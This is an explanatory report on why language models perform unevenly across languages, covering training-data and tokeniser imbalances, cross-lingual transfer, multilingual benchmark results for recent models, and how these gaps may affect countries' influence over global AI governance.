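# Uneven AI performance across languages and its effect on global AI governance

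## Who builds AI models and for which languages

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and produce text. They work better in English, and in a few other languages with a large written record online, than in most others. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the strongest models. A state may have less say in the global rules for a technology it uses if it has no leading developer and its people speak a language that the models handle poorly. It is an open question whether such states do have less say and, if so, whether language is the reason.

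In July 2026, governments received both facts in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 to assess the science of AI without prescribing policy. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) scheduled the findings for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

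### How a language model learns and reaches its users

A developer first collects an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, pieces that are often parts of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a sequence. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns spelling, grammar, facts and patterns of argument, and it learns most about the languages that make up most of the text.

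This first and most expensive stage is called pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train a model and to produce each answer afterwards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

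After pretraining, developers refine the model with examples of good answers and rewards for better ones, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing text. A developer who wants better Swahili can also take an existing model and pretrain it further on a large amount of Swahili text. This continued pretraining costs less than starting over, and many national programmes rely on it.

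Finished models reach the public in two ways. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send in text and get an answer back. This company, called the provider, decides who may use the model and on what terms, and usually charges business customers by the token. Alternatively, the developer can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt it.

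Whether a model's weights are open matters to states. The United Nations panel points out that with open weights, sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. However, the developer also cannot see or stop misuse, and users can remove the safeguards. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute HAI, sorted 95 notable models of 2025 by type of access. The most common type was release through an API, with 45 models. Some governments therefore want a sovereign model, one that a state or its institutions can run, inspect and change without a foreign provider's consent, although many programmes use the word more loosely.

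### Two countries and a few companies

Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel. The American and Chinese figures match those on the updated web page of the Stanford HAI chapter and come from a list that the research institute Epoch AI compiles by hand. Models qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited, so a modest model for a small language will rarely make the list. The list keeps growing, and the chapter itself used a snapshot from 12 February 2026 with 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. Later additions raised the American and Chinese totals by about a sixth but barely changed the ratio between them, which is a reason to trust the proportions more than the exact counts.

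Europe had two models in that February snapshot, one British and one French. Companies made more than 90% of the year's total, and three of them (OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11) made over 40%. A few private firms therefore largely decide which languages to train on and test in, and they have commercial reasons to begin with the languages of their largest markets.

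Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. According to the panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and everyone else 10%. These shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who gathered company announcements and other public records up to early 2025. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity but believe the distribution is broadly representative. They excluded any system that started up with less than 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, which will have left out many small national and university machines.

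A newer estimate, made by a different method, is similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips through customs records and domestic production data, and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is close to the panel's figure, but the share left for all other countries is perhaps 18%, compared with the panel's 10%. Neither method measures who uses the machines. Pilz and colleagues note that customers can rent many of them remotely, so a firm in Nairobi may train a model on chips in Virginia. The cloud company, or the government whose law binds it, could then cut off the firm's access.

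China's position in AI is changing faster than its share of chips would suggest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a Stanford analysis in which Chinese open-weight models had nearly caught up with the leading closed models by the end of 2025 and were slightly ahead of American open-weight ones. The analysis links China's emphasis on efficient models to US export controls, which have restricted sales of the best chips since October 2022. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (July 2026) described a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI as having all but erased the American lead. Kimi K3 had passed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website, but that ranking does not measure how well the model writes Hausa. Countries that build no frontier models of their own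 now have a second source of them, and many of these models can be downloaded.

### Seven thousand languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the panel reports that over 1,000 of them now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. To judge where developers could feasibly build language technology, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) scored languages on 29 features, including available text, internet access and education, in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, the source of the panel's figure. The figure excludes languages that AI already serves well. For 597 of the languages counted, most in Africa and Asia, fewer than three models or tools exist.

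The same researchers counted how many models and datasets developers had posted for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. When languages are ranked by number of models, the number for the language at rank *k* falls roughly as 1/*k*^α. Down to about rank 116, α is 0.89, so a language at twice the rank has a little over half as many models. Beyond that point α is 1.69, and a language at twice the rank has less than a third as many. The languages in the top 116 or so are, with few exceptions, official languages of states or international bodies. English has far more models than even this curve predicts, with up to 50,000 new ones in a single year, while the languages at the bottom gain about four.

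The number of people who speak a language explains only about 30% of the variation in how many AI models it has. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has around 85 million speakers and ten models. Occhini and colleagues attribute the high counts for small European languages to the European Union's support for minority languages, academic prestige and ready-made texts. A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text or speech for training and testing, however many people speak it.

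These counts measure effort, and a posted model may work badly or hardly at all. They also leave out closed commercial services, many of which answer in dozens of languages. To compare how well a model performs across languages, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, in each language. The language gap is the difference between a model's results in English and in another language on the same or equivalent tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, most experts agree that general-purpose AI cannot yet perform as well in languages with a much smaller digital presence as it does in English.

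### What AI governance consists of

No single body governs AI. Its norms are a mixture of laws, technical standards, company commitments and shared expectations, many of them non-binding. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, an earlier United Nations advisory body called them a patchwork "full of gaps" in which compliance often depends on goodwill.

The binding rules on AI are national and regional laws. Under European Union rules, for example, providers that place high-risk AI systems on the EU market will have to report serious incidents, wherever they are headquartered. Companies also make their own commitments. In 2025, twelve published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. Governments have also met at summits at Bletchley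 Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and in India (2026). The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue are the newest of these processes, and the only ones open by design to every member state.

A state can influence this system by passing a law that foreign firms must obey, putting its own experts on a standards committee, voting in the General Assembly, or refusing to sign a summit text until it is changed. Refusing to sign depends on leverage, the ability to win concessions because the other side loses more if there is no agreement.

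### How language might affect influence

The argument that language matters for governance begins with training data. When a language has little digital text, developers have little to train on, and models give worse answers in it. People who get worse answers use AI less, or switch to English or another widely used language. The answers they read draw on texts from other countries and carry those countries' political assumptions. With few users and little data, domestic firms struggle to build an alternative, so the state comes to rely on foreign providers for models, computing and terms of use. That reliance leaves it with little bargaining power when negotiators write norms for AI. The United Nations panel accepts much of this argument, including the warning that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity may lose the chance to shape governance.

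Any of these steps could fail. A model may carry over enough from related languages to perform well in a language with little training text. A bilingual population may use AI in English and lose nothing it cares about. Open weights may let a small country adapt a strong model without anyone's permission, and a country that depends entirely on others for AI still has its vote in the UN General Assembly. The argument depends on every step, and evidence for the early ones, such as models performing worse in Amharic than in English, does not establish the last.

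On a rival view, influence over AI norms comes from compute, money, market size and votes, and language is secondary. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, and that would still be true if every model worked equally well in every language. The European incident rules reach foreign companies because the European market is too valuable to leave. China has a well-resourced language and strong models, yet its six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If this view is right, spending an AI budget on a national-language model is the wrong way for a government to gain a voice abroad, though the model may still be useful to its citizens.

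Weak language support and weak influence may share a cause, so it is difficult to tell whether one leads to the other. Occhini and colleagues found that wealth, schooling and internet access predicted how many models a language has, even after accounting for the amount of data available in it. Poor countries would then tend to have both badly served languages and little influence, even if neither caused the other.

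The most informative cases are countries whose power does not match how well AI models handle their languages. Finnish and several Saami languages have far more models than their numbers of speakers would predict, yet neither of Europe's two notable models in the February count came from Finland. Nigeria governs in English, so its officials can use the best models in the language those models handle best, but many of its citizens speak Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Pidgin at home. The Gulf states have money and chips, but their everyday speech differs from the written Arabic that makes up most of the Arabic training text.

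## Why a model works better in some languages than in others

Most of a language model's pretraining text comes from the web, and much of the web is in English. This imbalance is the main cause of the language gap. Later stages of training widen the gap in some respects, but skills learned from English also carry over into other languages and narrow it.

### The supply of text

Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl uses a detector that can identify 160 languages and publishes the share of pages in each. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compare these shares with numbers of speakers. English accounts for 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers. The archive therefore holds about 13 times as many pages per speaker in English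 as in Arabic. The English figure must include second-language speakers, since native speakers are only about 5% of the world's population.

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". English also has a large share in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts whole sites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, almost unchanged from a year earlier. The shares of small languages are less reliable. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Many tools that sort web text by language cover no more than about 200 languages, according to *CommonLID* (2026), so a developer who filters by language can lose pages in the languages those tools leave out.

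Many languages have very little text available for training. mC4, a widely used multilingual collection, contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia. Those 600,000 tokens are equivalent to a handful of novels. The text in such languages also contains more errors and junk than the English text, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

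Developers then choose what to keep, and their choices favour English much more than the web does. Few companies publish the mix of languages in their training text, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from what the models write. They had each model produce 100,000 passages without any prompt and identified the language of each passage, on the assumption that a model writing freely uses languages in roughly the proportions of its training text. They checked the method on Llama 2, whose maker Meta did publish the mix, and the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). This check supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages in their estimates:

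| Share of text (%) | English | Russian | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 0.4 |

Russian has the second-largest share of the archive but makes up about 1% or less of the training text for each of the three models. The Chinese model was trained on far more Chinese text than the American ones, but its training text still has about three times as much English as Chinese.

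The part left for other languages is also uneven. *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for the programs that split text into tokens, uses a training mix that imitates real collections and includes 30 languages besides English. The mix has 266 times as many bytes of Russian as of Tamil. Since standard encoding uses three bytes for a Tamil letter and two for a Russian one, that is about 400 times as many letters.

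### Splitting text into tokens

Before pretraining, the developer builds a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If the sample is mostly English, most of the merges form English words or parts of them. "Government" becomes a single token, while the Amharic word for it may stay in several pieces.

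A sentence in a poorly covered language therefore needs more tokens. The translation company LILT ran the same conversations through several models in different languages and reported in *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance* that a dialogue in Korean or Arabic costs about 1.4 times as much as the same one in English.

Suppose a ministry runs a helpline on a commercial model that costs $5 per million tokens, and an average conversation takes 2,000 tokens in English. A million conversations then use 2 billion tokens and cost $10,000. In Korean, the same conversations take 2,800 tokens each and cost $14,000. If the provider charges the same rate in every language, the bill rises in proportion to the number of tokens, whatever that rate is.

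The extra tokens also use up the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 100 of these conversations in English but only 71 in Korean, so a Korean lawyer can fit less of a long case file into the model than an English-speaking colleague can. Answers also take longer, because the model writes one token at a time.

Prices differ by much more than 40% between models, so the surcharge alone would seldom decide whether a ministry adopts AI. But the surcharge is likely to be higher for languages such as Khmer or Amharic, which have much less digital text than Korean and Arabic.

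### What carries over from English

Factors other than the amount of training text affect how well a model works in a language. In tests by Takase and Honda, a Gemma 3 model solved 84% of a set of school maths problems in Swahili, against 96% in English. Yet Swahili and all the other languages outside Common Crawl's ten largest together make up only an estimated 7.5% of Gemma 3's training text.

Cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses skills learned in one language to work in another, explains much of the difference in performance between languages. A model uses the same weights for all its languages. Numerals, names, translated pages and passages that mix languages link the English "seven" to the Swahili "saba", so training tends to give the two words similar internal representations. A subtraction method that the model learned from English text then also works on a problem in Swahili.

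Takase and Honda's results offer some indirect evidence about which language the internal work depends on. They gave models maths problems in 11 languages and prompted them to work out the answers in English, Chinese or Japanese. The models from Meta and Google did best in English. Alibaba's Qwen models did about as well in Chinese as in English, or better, and LLM-jp, a Japanese model, did best in Japanese, which makes up an estimated third of its training text. A model seems to reason best in a language that is frequent in its training text, though not necessarily the most frequent one. By the same estimates, LLM-jp's training text contains more English than Japanese, and Qwen's contains more English than Chinese.

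Earlier researchers argued that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in effect translated from English internally. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues object in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) that this argument relied heavily on test data that GPT-3.5 itself had generated.

Their own experiment suggests that transfer also comes from languages other than English. They wrote short scenarios in 12 languages ("John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary"), each with a question ("did Mary deceive Lucy?"), and gave them to native speakers and to three models released in 2024 and early 2025. English was not the best language for any of the models. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly in Catalan and 82% in English. All three models were more accurate in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, while the effect of closeness to English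 was weaker or reversed. Catalan has far less text than English, but it seems to benefit from larger related languages.

Japanese has no such relatives among the large web languages. The models scored between 51% and 59% in it, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, while Japanese speakers scored 98%. The number of speakers also mattered much more for languages in non-Latin scripts than for those in the Latin alphabet. The test covers only one narrow skill, understanding short and rather contrived sentences, and these models are no longer the strongest. The results are better evidence of which languages improve a model's performance in others than of how useful a chatbot is in Japanese.

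Transfer works for skills that are the same everywhere, but it cannot supply facts missing from the English text. Takase and Honda separated the two by comparing models with different amounts of total training and of training in Japanese, measured as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. Scores on maths and exam questions in Japanese rose with the logarithm of total training, whatever language the text was in, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose in the same way, but only with training on Japanese text.

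Sarashina2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, scored 60 on the maths problems in Japanese, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 76. On a set of Japanese questions about Japan, the small model scored 52 and the large one 27. The small model also scored higher on one of the two other tests of cultural knowledge. These trends leave about 40% of the variation between models unexplained, and they come from one language and from models far smaller than frontier models. Japanese has a great deal of text, so the lack of local knowledge is probably worse in languages with less.

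Law and idiom should follow the same pattern, although the tests did not cover them separately. Japanese law determines how much notice a landlord in Osaka must give a tenant, but a model trained mostly on American text may give an answer based on American law, in fluent Japanese. In Japanese, a "cat's forehead" means a tiny plot of land, and a model trained on few examples of the phrase may take it literally.

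Adding English text improves a model's Japanese maths scores, so a company that judges its models by translated maths and exam questions has little reason to add Japanese text. The gap in general skills between languages can shrink as models grow, even without more Swahili text, but the models would still contain little information about Tanzania.

### Instructions, feedback and safety training

The public evidence suggests that the examples and ratings with which developers refine a model after pretraining are also mostly in English.

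*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. English made up 76.3% of the sample but is the online language of only 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8%, against 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. Developers who tune their models to do well on Chatbot Arena therefore tune them mainly to the preferences of English speakers. Companies also collect their own feedback, which may have a different mix of languages.

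The ready-made datasets that smaller developers use are also skewed towards English. Wilson and colleagues analysed about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face and found that English-only datasets drew 79% of all downloads up to the end of 2025. Their share was 68% in November 2025, so demand for other languages may be growing. Developers use these datasets at every stage of training.

Where data workers live does not determine the language of the data they prepare. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. Of these, 51 had worked directly for OpenAI and 33 had checked user preferences, which developers use as feedback. If a company pays workers in Nairobi to rate answers in English, the ratings mainly improve its model's English answers.

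Companies publish little about which languages their instruction and safety examples are in, so there is less evidence about their effects. In principle, a model trained in English to refuse a request for a poison recipe can refuse it in Zulu only to the extent that the training transfers. Refusing is a general behaviour, which should help, but the model must still recognise the request in a language it has seen little of. Local dangers are harder to handle because a slur or rumour that could start a riot in one city may not appear in any English safety example.

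### Wealth and language support

Text supply drives most of these effects, and it may depend on wealth, since richer societies publish more and go online sooner. Occhini and colleagues tested this in the study that produced the counts of models per language, which came from copies of Hugging Face archived each December from 2020 to 2025. They compared measures of AI resources, such as web text and active Wikipedia editors, with measures of development, such as income, schooling and internet use.

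A multilingual model can list hundreds of languages but serve few of them well, so a second count included only single-language models and datasets. This raised the Gini coefficient from 0.910 to 0.966, on a scale of inequality where 0 means all languages have equal shares and 1 means one language has everything.

Across languages, measures of AI resources such as text and datasets were correlated with one another, as were measures of regional development, but the two groups were only weakly related. Australia is much richer than Nigeria, yet 6.8% of Australia's languages have at least one model, compared with 14.7% of Nigeria's and 14% of those in the United States.

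Development still predicts how many models a language has about as strongly as AI resources do. The two are only weakly linked, but both can matter. In a second analysis, the strongest predictor was whether a translation of the Bible exists, ahead of the number of speakers. Missionaries translated the Bible into many languages of poor regions, and *CommonLID* notes that for some languages, religious writing is all that developers have for training language identification tools.

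A language can therefore have little support in a rich country if schools, publishers and governments do not use it. Over 90% of Morocco's 40 million or so people speak Moroccan Arabic, and the country has the necessary internet access and schooling, but developers have preferred standard written Arabic. Developers' tastes also play a part. Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in 2013, when Somali and Igbo had none. A language spoken in a poor country can still have good support if people have already produced text in it, or if someone decides to collect it.

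The weak link to wealth needs careful interpretation because Occhini and colleagues placed each language at one point on the map and gave it the income and schooling of the surrounding region. An Indigenous language in California therefore gets Californian income levels, however poor its speakers are. The analysis also gives a language with a few hundred speakers the same weight as Bengali. Governments mostly negotiate on behalf of countries with large official languages, and among those languages the link between wealth and support may be stronger.

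Official languages are the best supported because courts, schools and publishers produce text in them every day. Even if its country is not rich and it owns no AI chips, a government can add to this supply of text by releasing its laws, textbooks and parliamentary records in machine-readable form.

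## How large the differences between languages are

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from the American company Anthropic, reports exam scores in 42 languages. The model answered 92.9% of the questions correctly in English, 89.1% in Nepali and 76.7% in Igbo. Nepali and Igbo are both low-resource languages, but Nepali was 3.8 points behind English and Igbo was 16.2 points behind. An average over many languages can hide differences this large. The measured gap also depends on what the test asks and how the scores are compared.

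### Translated exams and local exams

Most comparisons are based on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. Researchers translate the questions to make multilingual tests. OpenAI's version, MMMLU, covers 14 languages, mostly widely spoken ones such as Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. Swahili and Yoruba are the only two from sub-Saharan Africa. Global MMLU, or GMMLU, covers 42 languages.

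Every language gets the same questions, so harder topics cannot explain a low score in Igbo. Translation errors can, such as the wrong word for a legal term, and the score alone does not reveal them. The translations also keep the cultural focus of the original. In their 2024 GMMLU paper, Singh and colleagues found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally specific knowledge, and that 86.5% of the questions about geography concern North America or Europe. A model could do well on the Swahili version while knowing almost nothing about Tanzanian land law.

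Other researchers collect questions that people already answer in their own languages. INCLUDE takes questions in 44 languages from regional academic and professional exams. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic now uses both kinds of test. The *System Card* (2026) for its June model, Claude Sonnet 5, covers GMMLU, INCLUDE and MILU.

Local exams can reveal that a model lacks local knowledge, and Takase and Honda found that such knowledge grows only with training text in the language concerned. But local exams also make languages harder to compare, because the exams differ. Candidates in Kerala and Punjab take different exams, so a two-point difference between Malayalam and Punjabi scores may come from the exams rather than the model. Some languages also lack exams in certain subjects. Nigeria examines its lawyers in English, for example, so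 there is no Igbo bar exam.

Multiple-choice questions measure reading and knowledge, so a model that drops the tone marks when it writes Yoruba loses no points. They also use standard written Arabic, not everyday speech. Many of the questions are on the public web, where developers collect training text, and Anthropic warns that a model may repeat a memorised answer instead of working it out. The English MMLU has been online for years, so memorised answers probably raise English scores more than Igbo ones and make the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

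### Points and error ratios

Two simple measures compare a score in English with a score in another language. The gap in points is the English score minus the other score. The ratio of error rates is the share of wrong answers in the other language divided by the share in English, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many mistakes in the other language.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a series of scores for Japanese, which the company uses to help explain why AI has recently spread faster in Japan. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

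| Test and model | English (%) | Japanese (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 70 | 50 | 20 | 1.7 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89 | 80 | 9 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o (August 2024) | 75 | 69 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 85 | 87 | −2 | 0.9 |

Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gap between English and Japanese accuracy on MMLU fell from 20 percentage points to 9. Wrong answers per 10,000 questions fell by 60% in Japanese, from 5,000 to 2,000, and by 63% in English, from 3,000 to 1,100. Japanese users therefore had a much better model than before, but they still got almost twice as many wrong answers as English speakers, and that ratio rose slightly, from about 1.7 to about 1.8.

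The right measure depends on the purpose. The number of errors, which fell a great deal, is the one to use when deciding whether a model is good enough for a Japanese helpline. Checking whether Japanese speakers get the same quality as English speakers also requires the ratio.

Raw scores understate the gap between languages because models can guess. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25%. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, the share it can answer is (score − 25) ÷ 75. By this estimate, GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer 60% of the questions in English and 33% in Japanese, a gap of 27 points instead of the 20 in raw scores. GPT-4o could answer about 85% and 73%, a gap of 12. The understatement is largest when models are weak, which is usually the case in the languages with the least text.

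The opposite problem affects strong models. Large exams contain faulty questions, and a model loses marks on them in any language. Sonnet 4.6's error rates on MMLU are 7.1% in English and 23.3% in Igbo, a ratio of 3.3. If 4% of the answer keys were wrong, removing those questions would lower the rates to about 3.1% and 19.3%, a ratio of more than 6. Once English scores are close to the maximum that a test allows, they can hardly rise, so other languages appear to catch up even if the model is still improving in English on harder work.

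The Japanese series also includes results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten possible answers per question. Scores on it are further from the maximum, and guessing helps less. GPT-4o had an error ratio of 1.8 on MMLU but only 1.2 on MMLU-Pro. A model gets many hard questions wrong in every language, so the two error rates move closer together. A ratio from one test is therefore a poor guide to the ratio on another.

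Microsoft writes that GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English, but the accompanying chart can be read as showing the reverse. The two-point difference is small either way, so the safer conclusion is that GPT-5 performs about equally well in the two languages on this test.

Results on Japanese professional exams are similar. According to Microsoft, accuracy rose from 50.8% with earlier models to over 90% with recent ones. The studies it cites cover the national exams for doctors and for radiological technologists, so the two figures may come from different exams. Japanese is also a favourable case because it has a large share of the web, a wealthy market and many researchers who test models in it.

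### Twelve languages with less text

Anthropic divides GMMLU's languages into 15 high-resource languages besides English, 14 mid-resource and 12 low-resource. For the low-resource group, it published individual scores for its own models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest models available in early 2026.

| Accuracy on GMMLU (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
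|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Nepali | 89.1 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| Sinhala | 88.1 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Swahili | 87.0 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Kyrgyz | 86.9 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Amharic | 86.7 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Hausa | 84.1 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Malagasy | 83.9 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Shona | 82.2 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Chichewa | 78.8 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
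| Igbo | 76.7 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| Average of all 42 languages | 88.7 | 90.1 | 91.8 |

On average, Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.4 points lower in other languages than in English, GPT-5.2 Pro 3.1 points lower and Gemini 3 Pro 2.7 points lower. The largest gaps were 16.2 points for Sonnet (in Igbo), 10.7 for GPT (in Yoruba) and 8.2 for Gemini (also in Yoruba). Even Gemini made about two and a half times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English.

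The three models are within 1.5 points of one another in English but 11.4 points apart in Igbo. Support for a language can therefore differ considerably between developers, even though the amount of text on the web is the same for all of them. Part of Gemini's lead must come from how Google selects data or trains its models. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' performance losses are concentrated in five African languages (Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali) and is researching ways to reduce them.

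Progress is also uneven within one company. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's average gap shrank from 5.4 points to 4.4, and the Yoruba score rose from 73.2% to 80.3%. But the Igbo score fell from 77.9% to 76.7%, the only decline among the twelve languages.

Kyrgyz does not fit the African pattern. It is related to Turkish, a high-resource language, and Moskvina and colleagues' results suggest that being related to a large language helps. Yet Gemini scores 6.1 points lower in Kyrgyz than in English, about the same gap as for Igbo. Poor translation of the Kyrgyz questions would also produce this gap, so the scores cannot show whether Gemini is actually weaker in Kyrgyz.

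A model's score depends partly on how long it reasons before answering. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on GMMLU with reasoning at full effort than with reasoning switched off, a larger difference than its average language gap. On a sample of English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 tokens per question, Sonnet 4.6 used 246 and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Longer reasoning may explain some of Gemini's lead, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 Pro had a smaller gap than Sonnet 4.6 while using fewer tokens. An agency that turns reasoning off to save money will probably get worse answers than the published scores suggest.

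### Indian languages

The gaps are smaller on MILU. Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.7% in English and an average of 2.3 points lower in the ten Indian languages. Its scores in Bengali and Kannada were within a point of its English score, and its lowest scores were 87.0% in Malayalam, 87.2% in Punjabi and 87.9% in Odia. The average gap was 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and no model had a gap of more than about 5 points in any of these languages.

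All five models that Anthropic compared on MILU scored higher in Hindi than in English. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered 96.3% of questions correctly in Hindi and 95.0% in English. These results rule out a large general weakness in reading Hindi, but they do not show that the models know Hindi better than English, because the questions may not be equally hard in each language. An English question about an Indian state's history may be difficult for reasons unrelated to English.

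India's exam culture may also inflate the scores. Millions of people prepare for competitive public exams, and websites publish past papers with answers, so a model may have been trained on some of the questions. Fewer of these websites exist in Odia, Punjabi and Malayalam than in Hindi, which could account for some of the difference in scores. African languages that schools and examining boards rarely use have almost no text of this kind.

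### Newer models

Anthropic's newest models perform better across languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports an average of 94.0% over the 42 GMMLU languages. In February, Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's strongest model, scored about 94% in English but averaged 90.1% over all the languages. The average error rate fell by about two-fifths in seven months. On MILU, Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%.

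Anthropic published only averages for Fable 5.1, which do not show how far Igbo or Yoruba still trails English. The February results allow a rough estimate, since the worst gap for each of the five models tested was 3.0 to 3.7 times the average gap. If Fable 5.1 scored 96% in English and followed the same pattern, its worst language would be 6 to 8 points behind English. This is an extrapolation from older models, and Anthropic could have done better if it had worked specifically on Igbo.

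The improvement is much smaller in Anthropic's mid-range models. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0% on GMMLU, only 0.3 points more than Sonnet 4.6 in February and 5 points less than Fable 5.1. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Many speakers of the languages with the largest gaps live in countries whose public agencies are least able to afford these prices, and text in these languages needs more tokens, which raises the bill further.

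### Following instructions

A small gap between languages in knowledge can go with a larger gap in use, because errors accumulate when a task takes several steps. Answering an exam question takes one step, but most useful work takes several, such as reading a request, keeping to its conditions, remembering what the user said earlier, and writing a usable reply. Suppose a model must get five steps right to finish a task, and gets each one right as often as GPT-4o got MMLU questions right, which was 89% of the time in English and 80% in Japanese. It would finish the task 56% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese, so a gap of 9 points per step would become 23 points for the whole task. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and models can notice and correct mistakes.

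In Japanese, GPT-4o scored 80% on MMLU but did little better than guessing on Moskvina and colleagues' comprehension test. It evidently had broad knowledge in Japanese but often failed to identify who had done what to whom. A translated exam can miss this weakness because a model can often recognise the right answer from a few key terms.

Multi-IF, a benchmark that He, Jin and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, tests more directly how well models follow instructions. It covers eight languages. Each conversation has three turns, and each turn adds requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. OpenAI's o1-preview, a strong model at the time, met the requirements 87.7% of the time at the first turn and 70.7% at the third, averaged over the languages. Error rates were generally higher in Hindi, Russian and Chinese, which use non-Latin scripts, than in the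 languages with Latin scripts. All three have many speakers, and Russian and Chinese are among the languages with the most text on the web.

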